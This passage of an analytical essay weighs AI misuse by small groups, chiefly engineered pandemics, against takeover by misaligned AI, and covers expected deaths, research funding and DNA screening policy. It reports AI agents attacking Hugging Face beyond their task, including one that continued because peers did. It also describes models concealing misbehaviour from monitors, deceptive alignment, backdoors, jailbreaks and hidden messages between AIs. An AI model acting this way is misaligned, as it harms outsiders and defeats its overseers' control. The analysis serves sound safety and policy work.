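| Epidemics above a million deaths, rough | 0.5% | 1 in 200 |
| Epidemics above 10,000 deaths, upper estimate | 13% | 1 in 8 |

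Published estimates of the chance of takeover fall between these two sets of figures, so the ranking depends on the yardstick. Carlsmith's original estimate of 5 per cent over about half a century is roughly 1 in 1,000 a year. That would mean 8 million expected deaths a year, more than 500 times Righetti's headline figure for attacks. Yet on the same estimate, a lone actor would be about five times as likely as a misaligned AI to cause a catastrophe in any given year. The superforecasters' estimate of 0.38 per cent for extinction from AI by 2100 is about 1 in 20,000 a year, which would put expected deaths from AI slightly above even the 305,000 for attacks. On the headline figure, attacks rank first only if the chance of a takeover in the next fifty years is below about 1 in 11,000.

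The calculation assumes that a takeover kills everyone, which Carlsmith's premises do not require. If a takeover killed a tenth of humanity and left the rest powerless, the first break-even point would rise to 1 in 57,000. The calculation also leaves out future people and attacks by states and organised groups.

The choice of measure can decide a policy question. In *When is it important that open weight models aren't released* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt considers open-weight models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons. He estimates that releasing them would kill about 100,000 people a year in expectation, mostly through a small added chance of a pandemic like COVID-19. He still thinks the benefits would probably be larger, because outside researchers could use the models for safety work and the public would see what AI can do.

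Greenblatt puts the chance of a takeover at roughly 30 per cent, and expects perhaps 20 per cent of humanity, or 1.6 billion people, to die from takeover and other causes. Lowering that toll by one part in 16,000, or 100,000 deaths, would make up for a year of the harm. Nobody could measure an effect that small, or even be sure the toll had fallen. Greenblatt calls the harm "a large tax in blood" and declines to campaign for release.

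### The case for putting misalignment first

A takeover has the larger worst case, which the expected-deaths figures already include. People who put misalignment first add that humanity could not recover from a takeover. An analyst could account for this by also counting the people who would otherwise be born later. Using an invented figure of 80 billion such people, the break-even point would fall from 1 in 570,000 to about 1 in 6 million. That lower threshold is useful only to someone who accepts counting future people and trusts probabilities that small.

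Irreversibility matters even to an analyst who counts only people alive today. After one attack, governments could tighten controls and stockpile treatments, which should make a second attack less likely or less deadly. After an AI takeover, nobody could act on what they had learned. Preventing a takeover therefore has to work the first time, which is a reason to start early whatever the exact probability.

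The third argument is that a misaligned AI would adapt to the measures against it. Terrorists adapt too, but one working alone has to find each weakness without help, whereas the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 could share what they learned with about 1,200 others. Adaptation is a good reason to distrust any estimate of how well a safeguard will work. But it matters because it makes a takeover more likely, so an analyst who has already included it in that probability should not count it again as a separate reason.

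Some critics doubt that an AI could kill everyone. *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 RAND report quoted in The Sociable, examined nuclear weapons, pathogens and geoengineering. It concludes that extinction would not be plausible unless an actor intended it, and that even then the actor would face "significant constraints", although combining methods could make extinction more likely. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, a RAND scientist writes that pandemics and nuclear war seem more real and tangible to him than AI doom. A commenter on *loss of alignment is not the high order bit for ai risk* argues that an AI that killed everyone would then have to run the whole world by itself, which would take far more ability than the killing.

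These are good reasons to expect survivors, but weaker reasons to give misalignment a lower priority. At Carlsmith's rough figure of a 1 in 1,000 chance a year, a takeover would have to kill only 14 million people on average to match Righetti's 14,000 expected deaths a year. An AI that needed human workers might keep them alive for years, but they would still have lost control of their future.

### Cheap weapons and rare malice

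The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) that once destruction becomes easy enough, society is no longer safe just because few people want mass death. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He imagines a history in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from household materials, and thinks people were lucky that real bombs need material that is very hard to produce.

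Bostrom's hypothesis is that at some level of technology the devastation of civilisation becomes extremely likely unless the world changes in basic ways. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or something equally bad, such as world output falling by more than half for over a decade. At present, states cannot reliably stop individuals from carrying out destructive acts, no institution reliably solves global problems, and people's motives vary widely. Some people, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

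The argument depends on large numbers. If *N* people have the means to attack, and each has a chance *p* of trying in a given year, the chance of at least one attempt is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ. With an invented *p* of one in ten million, the results are:

- 10,000 people with the means: 0.1 per cent
- 10 million people: 63 per cent
- 100 million people: more than 99.99 per cent

In the last case, halving everyone's willingness to attack would still leave a 99.3 per cent chance that someone does. Arresting or dissuading half of the would-be attackers lowers the risk a lot when few people have the means to attack, but hardly at all when nearly everyone does.

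The damage from each attack also matters. Bostrom imagines a world where five semi-skilled people could build one small nuclear bomb with a year's work, and thinks most cities would probably survive. If the same work produced a disease that could kill billions after one release, he thinks civilisation would probably last only a few years.

Righetti's AI scenario falls far short of that world. Its epidemics kill 2.5 million people on average, whereas 15 per cent of humanity is 1.2 billion. Risk also rises more slowly than the number of capable people in Righetti's simulations. The number of people able to make a virus rises elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000, but the chance of an epidemic rises only sevenfold, because most of the newly capable people are less inclined to try than the biologists were. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest a closer match when they write that orders of magnitude more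 skilled people would mean orders of magnitude more risk.

The economist Robin Hanson, in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, doubts that small groups are becoming more destructive. He has yet to see a data series that shows this trend, whether for guns, bombs, germs or computer hacking. He also worries that reasoning from extreme cases produces bad policy. The lack of a visible trend is decent evidence against the idea that ordinary progress steadily empowers attackers. It is weaker evidence against the possibility that a sudden discovery could empower them, since records of explosives up to 1944 would have shown no sign of the atomic bomb.

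It is hard to know how large the apocalyptic residual is. Righetti notes that al-Qaeda and the Islamic State directed their scientists towards weapons that do not spread from person to person, perhaps because a contagious disease would also kill their own side. That concern may restrain a lone attacker less. Almost all the experts he consulted thought the wish to start an epidemic was exceptionally rare, but several thought an attempt could plausibly happen once in a generation. Bostrom and Greenblatt both think one widely reported attack could inspire others, so *p* might rise sharply after the first success. However, COVID-19 does not seem to have made biological weapons more attractive to al-Qaeda or the Islamic State.

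### Could a small group cause extinction?

Righetti assumes epidemics far too small to kill everyone. If a small group had even a 1 in 570,000 chance a year of causing extinction, the headline figure for expected deaths from misuse would double. An analyst who compares the two risks by expected deaths therefore has to ask whether a small group or a misaligned AI is more likely to kill nearly everyone.

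Hendrycks and colleagues think engineered pandemics could threaten humanity's existence, partly because attackers have the advantage over health authorities. Thorstad (2023) quotes and criticises Toby Ord's version of this argument in *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)*. Ord expects access to biotechnology to widen the pool of capable people "thousands or millions of times", until it includes someone who wants a worldwide catastrophe. *AI and Cheap Weapons* points to mirror life, hypothetical bacteria built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary organisms. Immune systems might fail to recognise these bacteria, and scientists writing in *Science* in 2024 recommended that nobody create them.

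There are several reasons for doubt. RAND's conclusion about intent applies to people as well as to machines. According to *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, forecasters in the 2022 tournament thought biological disasters were less likely than nuclear war or AI to cause a catastrophe or extinction. Righetti also found that experts thought human-caused epidemics with more than 100 million deaths were far less likely than the record of natural epidemics would suggest. But there is little evidence of what experts think about extinction itself. *We don't know how concerned experts are about engineered pandemics* describes a survey in which the final estimate for extinction by 2100 was 1 per cent, but gives the figure little weight because the sample was very small and the participants were students already worried about existential risk.

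Nobody has shown that a small group could never cause human extinction, but it would need both an extremely rare motive and technology that does not yet exist. An AI that could invent an extinction-level organism for amateurs would have to be a better biologist than any human, and a system that capable might also be close to being able to take over. Evidence that AI could soon help someone cause an ordinary pandemic is therefore not evidence that extinction by a small group would come before an AI takeover.

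### The case for putting misuse first

The main argument for putting misuse first is that misuse requires less capable AI. *loss of alignment is not the high order bit for ai risk* starts from an estimate by the Future Fund, a grant-maker, of a 15 per cent chance that misalignment causes an existential catastrophe if people build AGI by 2070. The post argues that this estimate assumes humanity first survives people deliberately using weaker systems to cause harm.

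The logic is right, but the effect is small unless that earlier harm is itself existential, as one commenter replied. If the harm had a 10 per cent chance of destroying humanity, the 15 per cent would fall only to 13.5 per cent. For it to fall to 5 per cent, that chance would have to be two in three. The post also suggests that solving misuse might make alignment easier, or that attacks might lead governments to restrict AI research before AGI arrives. Either could lower the risk from misalignment, but that wouldn't show that misuse is the larger danger.

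The argument from timing is stronger for biological attacks. A War on the Rocks article argues that a rogue AI agent could not currently obtain a virus without people noticing, because the work still requires a trained technician. It predicts that automated laboratories will become more common in the 2030s. Until then, a misaligned AI would need human help with biology, while skilled attackers could do the work themselves. This does not apply to cyberattacks, where AI agents have already harmed outsiders without anyone asking them to.

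Misuse also has known actors and motives. Police have arrested people who wanted to cause mass death and can look for others like them, whereas nobody has caught an AI attempting a takeover. The probability of misuse is therefore easier to estimate, though not necessarily higher.

The argument about safeguards is the most useful for funders. A developer can already test whether a model refuses dangerous requests and whether a filter catches those the model answers. Tests for misalignment are harder to trust, and even the UK AI Security Institute's simulations reveal little about a system hiding its aims.

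For some decisions, misuse matters more even if takeover is the larger risk overall. *Open Questions On Open Weights* (2026) says that the best closed models are about six months ahead of the best open-weight ones. If companies learned to align their own models, they would have those six months to prepare for a dangerous open-weight model. The post therefore considers takeover by open-weight models a limited threat, and human misuse of them "more troubling". This conclusion depends on companies solving alignment and using the six months well. It would also make little difference to a regulator deciding how to supervise a company's most capable closed model.

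### Why a single ranking can mislead

Nobody can estimate these probabilities accurately enough to compare them with a break-even point of 1 in 570,000. Righetti warns that it is already hard to distinguish a once-in-1,000-years event from a once-in-10,000-years event. *Critical review of The Precipice* quotes Ord's view that large differences between risks make it very important to work on the right ones, but that the largest risks are "among the least well understood".

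Even a careful calculation can contain a hidden mistake. Bostrom's example is an American nuclear test in 1954. The scientists predicted an explosion of 6 megatons, within a range of 4 to 8, but it was 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not contribute. There might similarly be a convincing argument that the chance of takeover is only one in a million a year. If there is a 1 per cent chance that the argument is wrong, and the true figure would then be 1 in 1,000, the possibility of error alone contributes 1 in 100,000. That is ten times the original estimate and well above the break-even point.

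A little doubt is therefore enough to rank takeover first by expected deaths. But the same doubt would raise the estimate for extinction by a small group, or for a physics experiment that destroys the planet, another of Bostrom's examples. An analyst who reasoned this way without further evidence would rank risks mostly by how many people they could conceivably kill.

Faster progress in AI raises both risks, because it makes more people capable of an attack and brings systems capable of takeover closer. Someone who raises one estimate for this reason should usually raise the other too. Work on one risk can also affect the other, as in the trade-off between alignment and misuse that Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung describe. They think the size of the trade-off depends on the technique and the circumstances, so researchers have to investigate it case by case. Ranking the risks by size doesn't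 show whether a particular project would lower both or lower one and raise the other.

### Dividing a budget

In this example, a foundation has $40 million to spend in four $10 million grants. Attacks cause 14,000 expected deaths a year, as in Righetti's scenario, and the other numbers are invented. A takeover has a yearly probability of 1 in 100,000, which means 80,000 expected deaths a year. Each grant goes to the best project left in its field, so each later grant in that field achieves less. The table gives the expected deaths each grant would prevent per year, with the share of the field's risk it would remove in brackets.

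| Grant within the field | Attacks | Takeover |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2,800 (20%) | 1,600 (2%) |
| Second | 1,400 (10%) | 1,200 (1.5%) |
| Third | 700 (5%) | 800 (1%) |
| Fourth | 350 (2.5%) | 400 (0.5%) |

Spending all four grants on stopping takeover, the larger risk, would prevent 4,000 expected deaths a year. Spending them all on stopping attacks would prevent 5,250, and spending two on each would prevent 7,000, the most of any split.

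That answer depends on the chance of takeover, which nobody knows. If it were 1 in 10,000, every figure in the last column would be ten times larger, and all four grants should go to work on takeover. If it were 1 in 1,000,000, all four should go to work on attacks. Each field should get at least one grant if the chance is between about 1 in 460,000 and 1 in 14,000.

A foundation that accepted Carlsmith's rough estimate of 1 in 1,000 would give all its grants to work on misalignment, provided that even the fourth grant cut takeover risk by more than 0.035 per cent. If the fourth grant cut the risk by less, it would prevent fewer deaths than the first grant against attacks. Nobody has a method for showing that a grant has an effect of that size, so the foundation would still have to judge whether the proposed projects would work.

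The table also leaves out projects that help with both risks. Suppose that better security against the theft of AI models would cut attacks by 5 per cent and the chance of takeover by 1.5 per cent. With the original takeover risk of 1 in 100,000 a year, it would prevent 700 + 1,200 = 1,900 expected deaths a year. Only the first grant against attacks would prevent more, but a foundation that ranked the two risks and considered only projects aimed at the higher-ranked one might never have looked at model security.

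## What the ranking changes in research

Whether misuse or misalignment ranks higher matters little for research that lowers both risks, such as work on better security for AI models. The ranking matters more for research that lowers only one risk, and most for research that lowers one and raises the other.

### The research each risk calls for

Work against misuse by small groups is partly about AI models and partly about disease:

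- *Uplift trials* help developers decide which models need safeguards.
- *Refusal training* rewards a model for declining dangerous requests, even when the user insists.
- *Classifiers* are separate programs that check what users type and what the model writes back. They can stop a dangerous answer even if the model fails to refuse.
- *Data filtering* removes hazardous material before training, so that the model never learns it, and *unlearning* tries to remove the knowledge afterwards. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025), from an industry body, describes how well these methods work as an open research question.
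- *Biological defences* include earlier detection of outbreaks and faster development of vaccines and treatments.

Research on misalignment is mostly about the systems themselves:

- *Deception detection* looks for signs that a model is giving answers that contradict what it has learned, or behaving well only because it expects a test.
- *Interpretability* studies the calculations inside a model, to explain its behaviour or find goals that its answers do not reveal.
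- *Oversight* research looks for ways to check work that people could not do themselves, often with help from other AI systems.
- *Training for reliable goals* tries to make a model keep its intended aims in situations it did not meet in training.
- *AI control* assumes that such training may have failed, and looks for ways to get useful work from a system that might be trying to sabotage it.

Reliable goals are hard to produce because developers have to reward something they can measure, which is only a stand-in for what they want. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) cites an experiment in which training a model harder on such a stand-in first improved its real performance and then made it worse. A similar problem arose when the agents attacked Hugging Face in pursuit of a passing score.

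### Ngo's parallels

In *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, Ngo argued that people who try hard enough to prevent misuse will also do much of the work that prevents misalignment. His simplest example is monitoring. A company that watches for dangerous users has to record activity, flag what looks suspicious and have someone review it. Watching for dangerous models requires much the same process.

The attack on Hugging Face supports him, since OpenAI thinks the guardrails on its public products would have flagged it. Großmann quotes an agent that called the attack outside the intended scope, then proposed to continue because its peers were doing it. A monitor that read this reasoning would have had a good chance of catching the attack.

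Monitoring is less dependable against a model that hides its intentions. Großmann cites research in which training models against a monitor of their written reasoning encouraged them to conceal misbehaviour, and other work in which monitoring became less reliable when agents knew about it. Human attackers hide their intentions too, but a novice who needs help eventually has to ask for it, while a misaligned model may not need to ask.

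Ngo also compares backdoors with deceptive alignment. A *backdoor* is a hidden trigger that someone plants during training so that a particular input makes the model behave very differently. A *deceptively aligned* model behaves well until circumstances favour its real aim. In both cases a few unusual inputs cause a radical change in behaviour, so a method that detects one might detect the other. Backdoors are easier to study because researchers can plant one and test whether a detector finds it.

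Finding backdoors would help against misuse, but mainly misuse by insiders. *AI-enabled coups*, a forum post about small groups that seize power, recommends audits to check that nobody has made an AI secretly loyal to them. A lone attacker who wants help with a virus doesn't need a backdoor, so this parallel is less useful than the monitoring one for comparing misaligned AI with misuse by small groups.

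Ngo's other technical example compares *jailbreaks*, inputs that get a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse, with *steganography*, in which AI systems hide messages to each other in ordinary-looking text. In both cases an input might make an AI do something bad, although a person usually sends the jailbreak and another AI sends the hidden message. Making models harder to manipulate should therefore help with both risks, but it would not stop two misaligned systems that were willing to cooperate without being manipulated.

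The table extends the comparison to the rest of the research. The entries are rough judgements, since nobody has measured most of these effects.

| Research | Use against small groups | Use against misaligned AI |
|---|---|---|
| Uplift trials | High | Low, because a capable system does not need a novice |
| Refusal training | High | Some, if the model also rejects harmful steps in its own plans |
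| Classifiers and monitoring | High | High for open misbehaviour, lower for hidden misbehaviour |
| Data filtering | High if it works | Some, because the system also lacks the knowledge |
| Biological defences | High | High if the AI would use a disease, otherwise none |
| Deception detection | Low | High |
| Interpretability | Some | High if it works |
| Oversight of capable systems | Low | High |
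| Training for reliable goals | Mixed | High |

Interpretability could help prevent misuse by small groups by revealing that a model has dangerous knowledge before anyone asks for it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) examines whether interpretability helps researchers identify dangerous capabilities or detect deception, and whether they could do either just as well without it. Biological defences would have saved lives in both hypothetical epidemics at the start of this comparison.

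A funder's ranking of the two risks should therefore have the most influence on choices such as the one between uplift trials and research on oversight, and little influence on whether to fund monitoring.

### Why better alignment could help a malicious user

The tradeoff that Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung describe arises because techniques that make a system predictable and useful for its developer could also make it useful for a terrorist or a dictator. They consider a strong version of this argument from Simon Friederich, who reasons that a completely aligned AGI would by definition do whatever its operators want, even if they want to dominate everyone else. They reply that this depends on whose goals the system has. If it were aligned with the interests of everyone who matters morally, it would not ignore any of their interests.

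Alignment also comes in degrees. A system might be aligned well enough not to attempt a takeover, but not well enough to carry out a criminal's plan over several months. Such a plan would be easier with a system that keeps following its user's wishes as they change than with one whose goals happen to match the user's today. Whether alignment research raises misuse risk therefore depends on what particular techniques do in practice. These are the main ones that Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung examine:

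| Technique | Purpose | How it could serve misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Representation engineering | Changes signals inside a model to make it, for example, more honest | The same method can make the model less honest |
| Reinforcement learning from human feedback | Trains a model towards answers that people rate highly | Someone else can choose the raters |
| Direct preference optimisation | Does the same more simply, without a separate model of people's preferences | Someone else can choose the preferences, with less work |
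| Constitutional AI | Trains a model on ratings that another AI gives | Its developers acknowledge that it makes harmful systems easier to train |
| Corrigibility | Makes a system accept changes to its goals | Whoever controls the system can give it new goals |

Most of these uses require more access than a chat window gives. Representation engineering needs access to a model's internals, which only its developer has unless someone steals or publishes the parameters. But ordinary users can still benefit from the results. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out that training a model to be helpful and honest makes it more likely to pass on hazardous information. Training it to be harmless counteracts this, but they think a model without any of this training would be much less dangerous.

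The argument is strongest for actors who already control a model or can give orders to the people who do. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, document how alignment methods can serve censorship. They cite a report that China's internet regulator requires developers to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that their models must refuse. About half concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. Refusal training, which other developers use against terrorists, can thus keep a population from learning about its own government. Ball and Hackemann still consider alignment research necessary.

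The tradeoff is probably much weaker for small groups. Companies already train models to be helpful because customers pay for it, so research on detecting hidden aims would add little to what a lone attacker can get from a model. A small group could more plausibly benefit from alignment research by applying published techniques to an open-weight model.

In the earlier budget example, the first grant against takeover prevented 1,600 expected deaths a year, while attacks caused 14,000. That grant would do more harm than good only if it raised the risk of attacks by more than 1,600 ÷ 14,000, or about 11 per cent. It is hard to see how a paper on deception detection could raise the risk that much. A cheap way to retrain any model to follow any set of goals might come closer. But this calculation leaves out misuse by governments and companies, where Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung's argument is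 strongest.

### Training a model to refuse

One could reply that a well-aligned model would refuse to help a terrorist, because its developer wants it to refuse. The forum post *Alignment is not all you need* suggests that alignment might help against misuse in this way if the most capable models had safeguards that nobody could remove.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung doubt that models will refuse harmful requests reliably enough. Developers want a model to be helpful and honest as well as harmless, and users can exploit conflicts between these aims. A small amount of further training can also undo refusals. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung acknowledge that a technique can fail to prevent misuse without making it more likely, but they fear a partial success, in which a system is obedient enough to carry out a long plan but cannot reliably refuse someone who would misuse it.

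Developers can add classifiers to catch some of the harmful requests that a model fails to refuse. Großmann objects that filters have limits in principle, because researchers have constructed models for which no efficient filter can tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. Such a construction is weak evidence about how often an ordinary filter would fail against a novice. A safeguard that stopped nine attackers in ten would still be worth having, but it would be worth much less if one success could start a pandemic.

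It is also hard to measure how well refusal works. Großmann describes an experiment in which models trained on texts about evaluation procedures refused harmful prompts more often in safety tests. Their scores might therefore overstate how safely they would behave with real users. Tests for misalignment have the same weakness, so research on tests that a model cannot recognise would help with both risks.

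Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung expect that an AGI with a firm goal of resisting misuse would usually succeed, because it would be cleverer than the people trying to misuse it. But customers may not want an assistant that resists instructions, and many safety researchers want systems to be corrigible. An AI that resists a thief's attempt to change its goals might also resist a developer's attempt to correct a mistake.

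The ranking affects how open to correction a system should be. Someone who thinks misalignment is the larger risk has reason to prefer a system that its developer can always correct, even if a thief could then redirect it. Someone more worried about misuse might accept a system whose refusals are harder to remove, even for its developer. Storing the model's parameters securely would ease this tradeoff, because a thief must obtain them to redirect the system.

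### Approaches that may avoid the tradeoff

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think robustness research is a good candidate. It aims to keep a system's behaviour stable when it meets unusual or hostile inputs, without giving anyone a new way to choose its goals. This would reduce misuse directly by making jailbreaks harder. They add that a perfectly robust system could be dangerous if its goals were wrong from the start, because nobody could redirect it.

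They also consider AI control promising. Restricting what a system can do does not make it more obedient to a malicious user, and a company could use information about who uses its systems, and how, to prevent misuse as well. A commenter on *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*, an annual survey of the field, worries that control raises the risk of catastrophe by making early warning signs less likely. This is a good reason for companies to publish what their controls detect, but it does not justify doing without controls.

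Developers could also build systems whose goals have strict limits in time and scope, or that follow learned habits instead of making plans. Either might reduce the danger of takeover without giving users finer control. But companies would have to accept less useful agents, because long-term planning is part of what makes an agent valuable. Aligning a system with everyone's interests avoids the tradeoff between the two risks in theory, but someone with access could retrain it to serve only their own. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung are more hopeful about governance, because most social measures they consider lower one risk without raising the other.

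They also recommend that papers on alignment techniques include a short assessment of whether the technique would help malicious actors. Safety tests before a system's release, they add, should cover misuse by its designers and by people who steal it, as well as by ordinary users.

### How researchers divide their effort

Recent counts sort safety research by method or type of organisation, not by threat model. The largest is in *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026), which examines how little AI safety research addresses racism. It covers 69,290 papers from the main tracks of ten conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics between 2020 and 2025. Language models used the titles and abstracts to identify 2,182 papers with safety as the main subject or an equal one, then assigned each a main topic. A model from a different family chose the same broad group of topics about 85 per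 cent of the time. Safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025, or from 0.5 to 6.4 per cent of all papers covered.

The next table sorts Silva's topics by threat model. The sorting is approximate and is not part of the original study.

| Likely use | Main topics | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly misuse | Red-teaming, or attacking models to find weaknesses (422); resistance to hostile inputs (127); safeguards (124); biological risk (1) | 674 (31%) |
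| Mostly misalignment | Interpretability (761); oversight (113); theory of goal-directed agents (37); deception (14); deliberately flawed models for study (3); control (2) | 930 (43%) |
| Both or unclear | Alignment training (398); tests for harmful output (91); other topics (89) | 578 (26%) |

The table shows more attention to misalignment only because interpretability is classed under it. If interpretability were classed as work on both risks, the misalignment row would fall to 169 papers. Most papers in the misuse row are not about mass-casualty attacks, since red-teaming covers harmful output of any kind.

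Silva's count includes few papers on the most specific dangers on either side, with only 28 on deception, control, biological risk and tests for dangerous capabilities combined. Biosecurity researchers and AI companies often publish elsewhere, so the small number doesn't mean that hardly anyone works on these subjects. The count would not include a RAND report or an Anthropic system card, and it also leaves out workshop papers and the conference tracks for datasets and benchmarks.

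Staff counts have similar gaps. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimates that 620 full-time staff worked on technical safety in September 2025 and 489 on policy, advocacy and other non-technical work. Its author used an AI research tool to find organisations, then estimated staff numbers from their websites. When a reader asked whether the total included misuse, the author replied that many of the technical staff worked on subjects relevant to both risks. The count lists all 40 people it attributes to Anthropic under interpretability, although the company also develops classifiers. It also omits SecureBio, which writes tests of AI for biological risk.

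*Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* estimates that more than 500 people at AI companies work on adjusting models' behaviour through training, whereas the other count is only 85 technical safety staff at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI combined. The review's page on *Safeguards (inference-time auxiliaries)* adds more than 100 people who work on classifiers and similar defences. Much of this gap must come from different definitions of safety work. The review also deliberately excludes most misuse research, so it doesn't measure how the field divides its effort.

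Older counts of papers do not separate the risks either. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) deliberately groups research on preventing accidents with research on preventing misuse. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds 255 safety and reliability papers from companies and 438 from universities between January 2020 and March 2025. The company papers are mostly about alignment and testing, which can help reduce either risk.

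None of these sources breaks down grants by threat model. A foundation that wants to fund neglected work would therefore have to make its own list of projects and identify which risk each one would reduce and who already funds it.

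## What the ranking changes in policy

A government that ranks the two risks wrongly wastes its own money, as a funder would, but it also burdens other people, such as biologists who wait longer for DNA or companies that delay a product. Policymakers therefore have to ask whom a measure would burden as well as which threat it would reduce.

### Seven measures and whom they constrain

The entries in this table are rough judgements.

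| Measure | Threat that best justifies it | Whom it constrains | Other benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA synthesis screening | Small groups | DNA suppliers and their customers | Could stop a misaligned AI that had to order DNA |
| Access controls | Small groups | Users, especially biologists | Few |
| Capability thresholds | Both | AI developers | |
| Security of model weights | Both | AI developers | |
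| Incident reporting | Misalignment | AI developers | Can reveal patterns of misuse |
| Outside evaluators | Misalignment | AI developers | Can check a company's uplift tests |
| Slowing frontier development | Misalignment | Leading developers and their customers | Gives time to prepare for attacks |

In *DNA synthesis screening*, companies that sell made-to-order DNA check both the DNA ordered and the customer's identity. Either check might have stopped the man who started an epidemic in the opening example. The misaligned system in the company laboratory would have ordered in the name of a legitimate business, so only the check on the DNA would have helped much.

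*Access controls* reserve the most capable biological tools for people whose identity and purpose the developer has checked. They also restrict honest scientists. Some scientists warn that tighter restrictions could hold back medical breakthroughs, including new drugs, according to SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026). Vetting users does little about a misaligned system, because the danger comes from the system itself.

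Securing a model's weights (its parameters) makes it harder for criminals or foreign governments to steal the model and for a misaligned system to copy itself elsewhere. The developer bears most of the cost.

Incident reporting and outside evaluators matter most for misalignment because AI companies hold nearly all the evidence. Outsiders know how many agents joined the July attack on Hugging Face because OpenAI let independent researchers examine its records. Police have their own sources on human attackers, though company reports could also help bodies such as MI5's new assessment centre. Staff at Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity non-profit, want better ways to pass signs of misuse to the police. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Joshua, Janika and Tessa, 2026) calls this an "increasingly crucial complement" to refusals and access controls.

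### The letter of June 2026

On 3 June 2026, a group of scientists, technologists and former officials published a letter calling for mandatory DNA synthesis screening in the United States, according to GEN's *Open Letter* (2026). Two think tanks organised it, the conservative-leaning Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) and the non-partisan Institute for Progress, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in *Sam Altman, Dario Amodei urge Congress to guard against AI-enabled bioweapons* (2026). FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) contains the text and the signatories' names. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI all signed, although their companies compete with one another. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, also signed.

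The signatories wanted Congress to act "this session". Suppliers of synthetic DNA and manufacturers of the machines that make it would have to check requests for dangerous sequences and verify their customers. Suppliers would also have to keep records so that investigators could trace a threat the first check missed.

None of this was new. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) dates the first efforts to 2002, when scientists made poliovirus by chemical synthesis, and describes later American practice as a series of reactive steps. Suppliers formed a consortium for voluntary screening in 2009. The signatories said their case did not depend on any particular view of AI, and called the evidence about present-day threats "genuinely mixed".

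That explains how people who disagree about AI could sign the same letter. Andrew Weber, Drew Endy and Kevin Esvelt all signed it, and three months later drew quite different conclusions from Anthropic's five cases of biological research. Another signatory was Sayash Kapoor, co-author of *AI Snake Oil*, a book sceptical of many claims about AI.

The law that the AI executives asked for would regulate DNA suppliers and place no new duty on AI companies, although Semafor reported that the executives had called for laws to prevent people from using AI to create bioweapons. WinBuzzer's *AI Leaders From Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft Back DNA Screening* (2026) quotes David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist who also signed, as saying that screening may sometimes fail and that AI companies will then "have to step up".

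The letter is therefore good evidence that the rivals consider screening worth its cost, but weak evidence that they consider misuse a larger risk than misalignment, because someone who ranked misalignment far higher could still sign it.

### Objections to screening

One technical objection to screening is that it will become less reliable. Suppliers compare orders with lists of known dangers, and CSIS warns in *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* that such lists will probably miss AI-generated agents over time. CSIS proposes using AI to judge what a sequence would do. Joshua and colleagues, who support screening, accept that it may turn out less robust than they had hoped and say they would then give it lower priority.

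Their targets for 2030 also allow for gaps. They want more than 80 per cent of suppliers to screen, and 90 per cent to identify dangerous sequences correctly in realistic tests. If the second figure applies to suppliers that screen, about 72 per cent of the industry would be screening well (0.8 × 0.9). An attack would be harder but still possible. Christine Wormuth, who signed the letter and heads the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit, wants screening to be one layer of several, including managed access to AI tools. In *Newly created viruses are a warning*, Guerra (2026) also argues for layers, and wants them in place before anyone demonstrates an AI-enabled weapon.

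Other objections concern the rules and who writes them. Ram (2026), in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*, pointed out in October that a federal standard was about to require suppliers to recognise sequences by their function, although the government had not issued the guidance it had promised. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, lists regulatory capture, in which an industry bends the rules to its own advantage, among the policy challenges. Suppliers that already screen would gain from a law that imposed the same cost on their competitors. That is a reason to have someone other than the suppliers set the standard, though it does not make the law a bad one.

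Hopkins also notes that a US law cannot bind a foreign company that sells only to foreign customers. But she thinks requiring screening as a condition of selling to Americans could spread the practice abroad, because many suppliers want access to the US market.

Portside's *What AI Can and Cannot Do in Biosecurity* (2026), a reprint of a piece by the epidemiologist Katelyn Jetelina, raises the possibility that AI leaders talk of catastrophe to impress investors or to distract from unpopular issues such as their growing wealth. Jetelina doesn't know whether they do, and guesses that the truth is somewhere in the middle. Her question is reasonable to ask of forecasts of catastrophe, but it is a weak objection to screening, which biologists recommended long before these companies existed.

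### What Congress has done since

By 12 November 2026, Congress had not made screening mandatory. The main measures had reached these stages:

| Measure | Who would have to screen | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| S. 3741 | All suppliers to US customers | Introduced in the Senate in January |
| H.R. 10197 | Suppliers in interstate and foreign commerce | Introduced in the House in August |
| H.R. 3029 | Nobody; it supports voluntary standards | House passed it in July |
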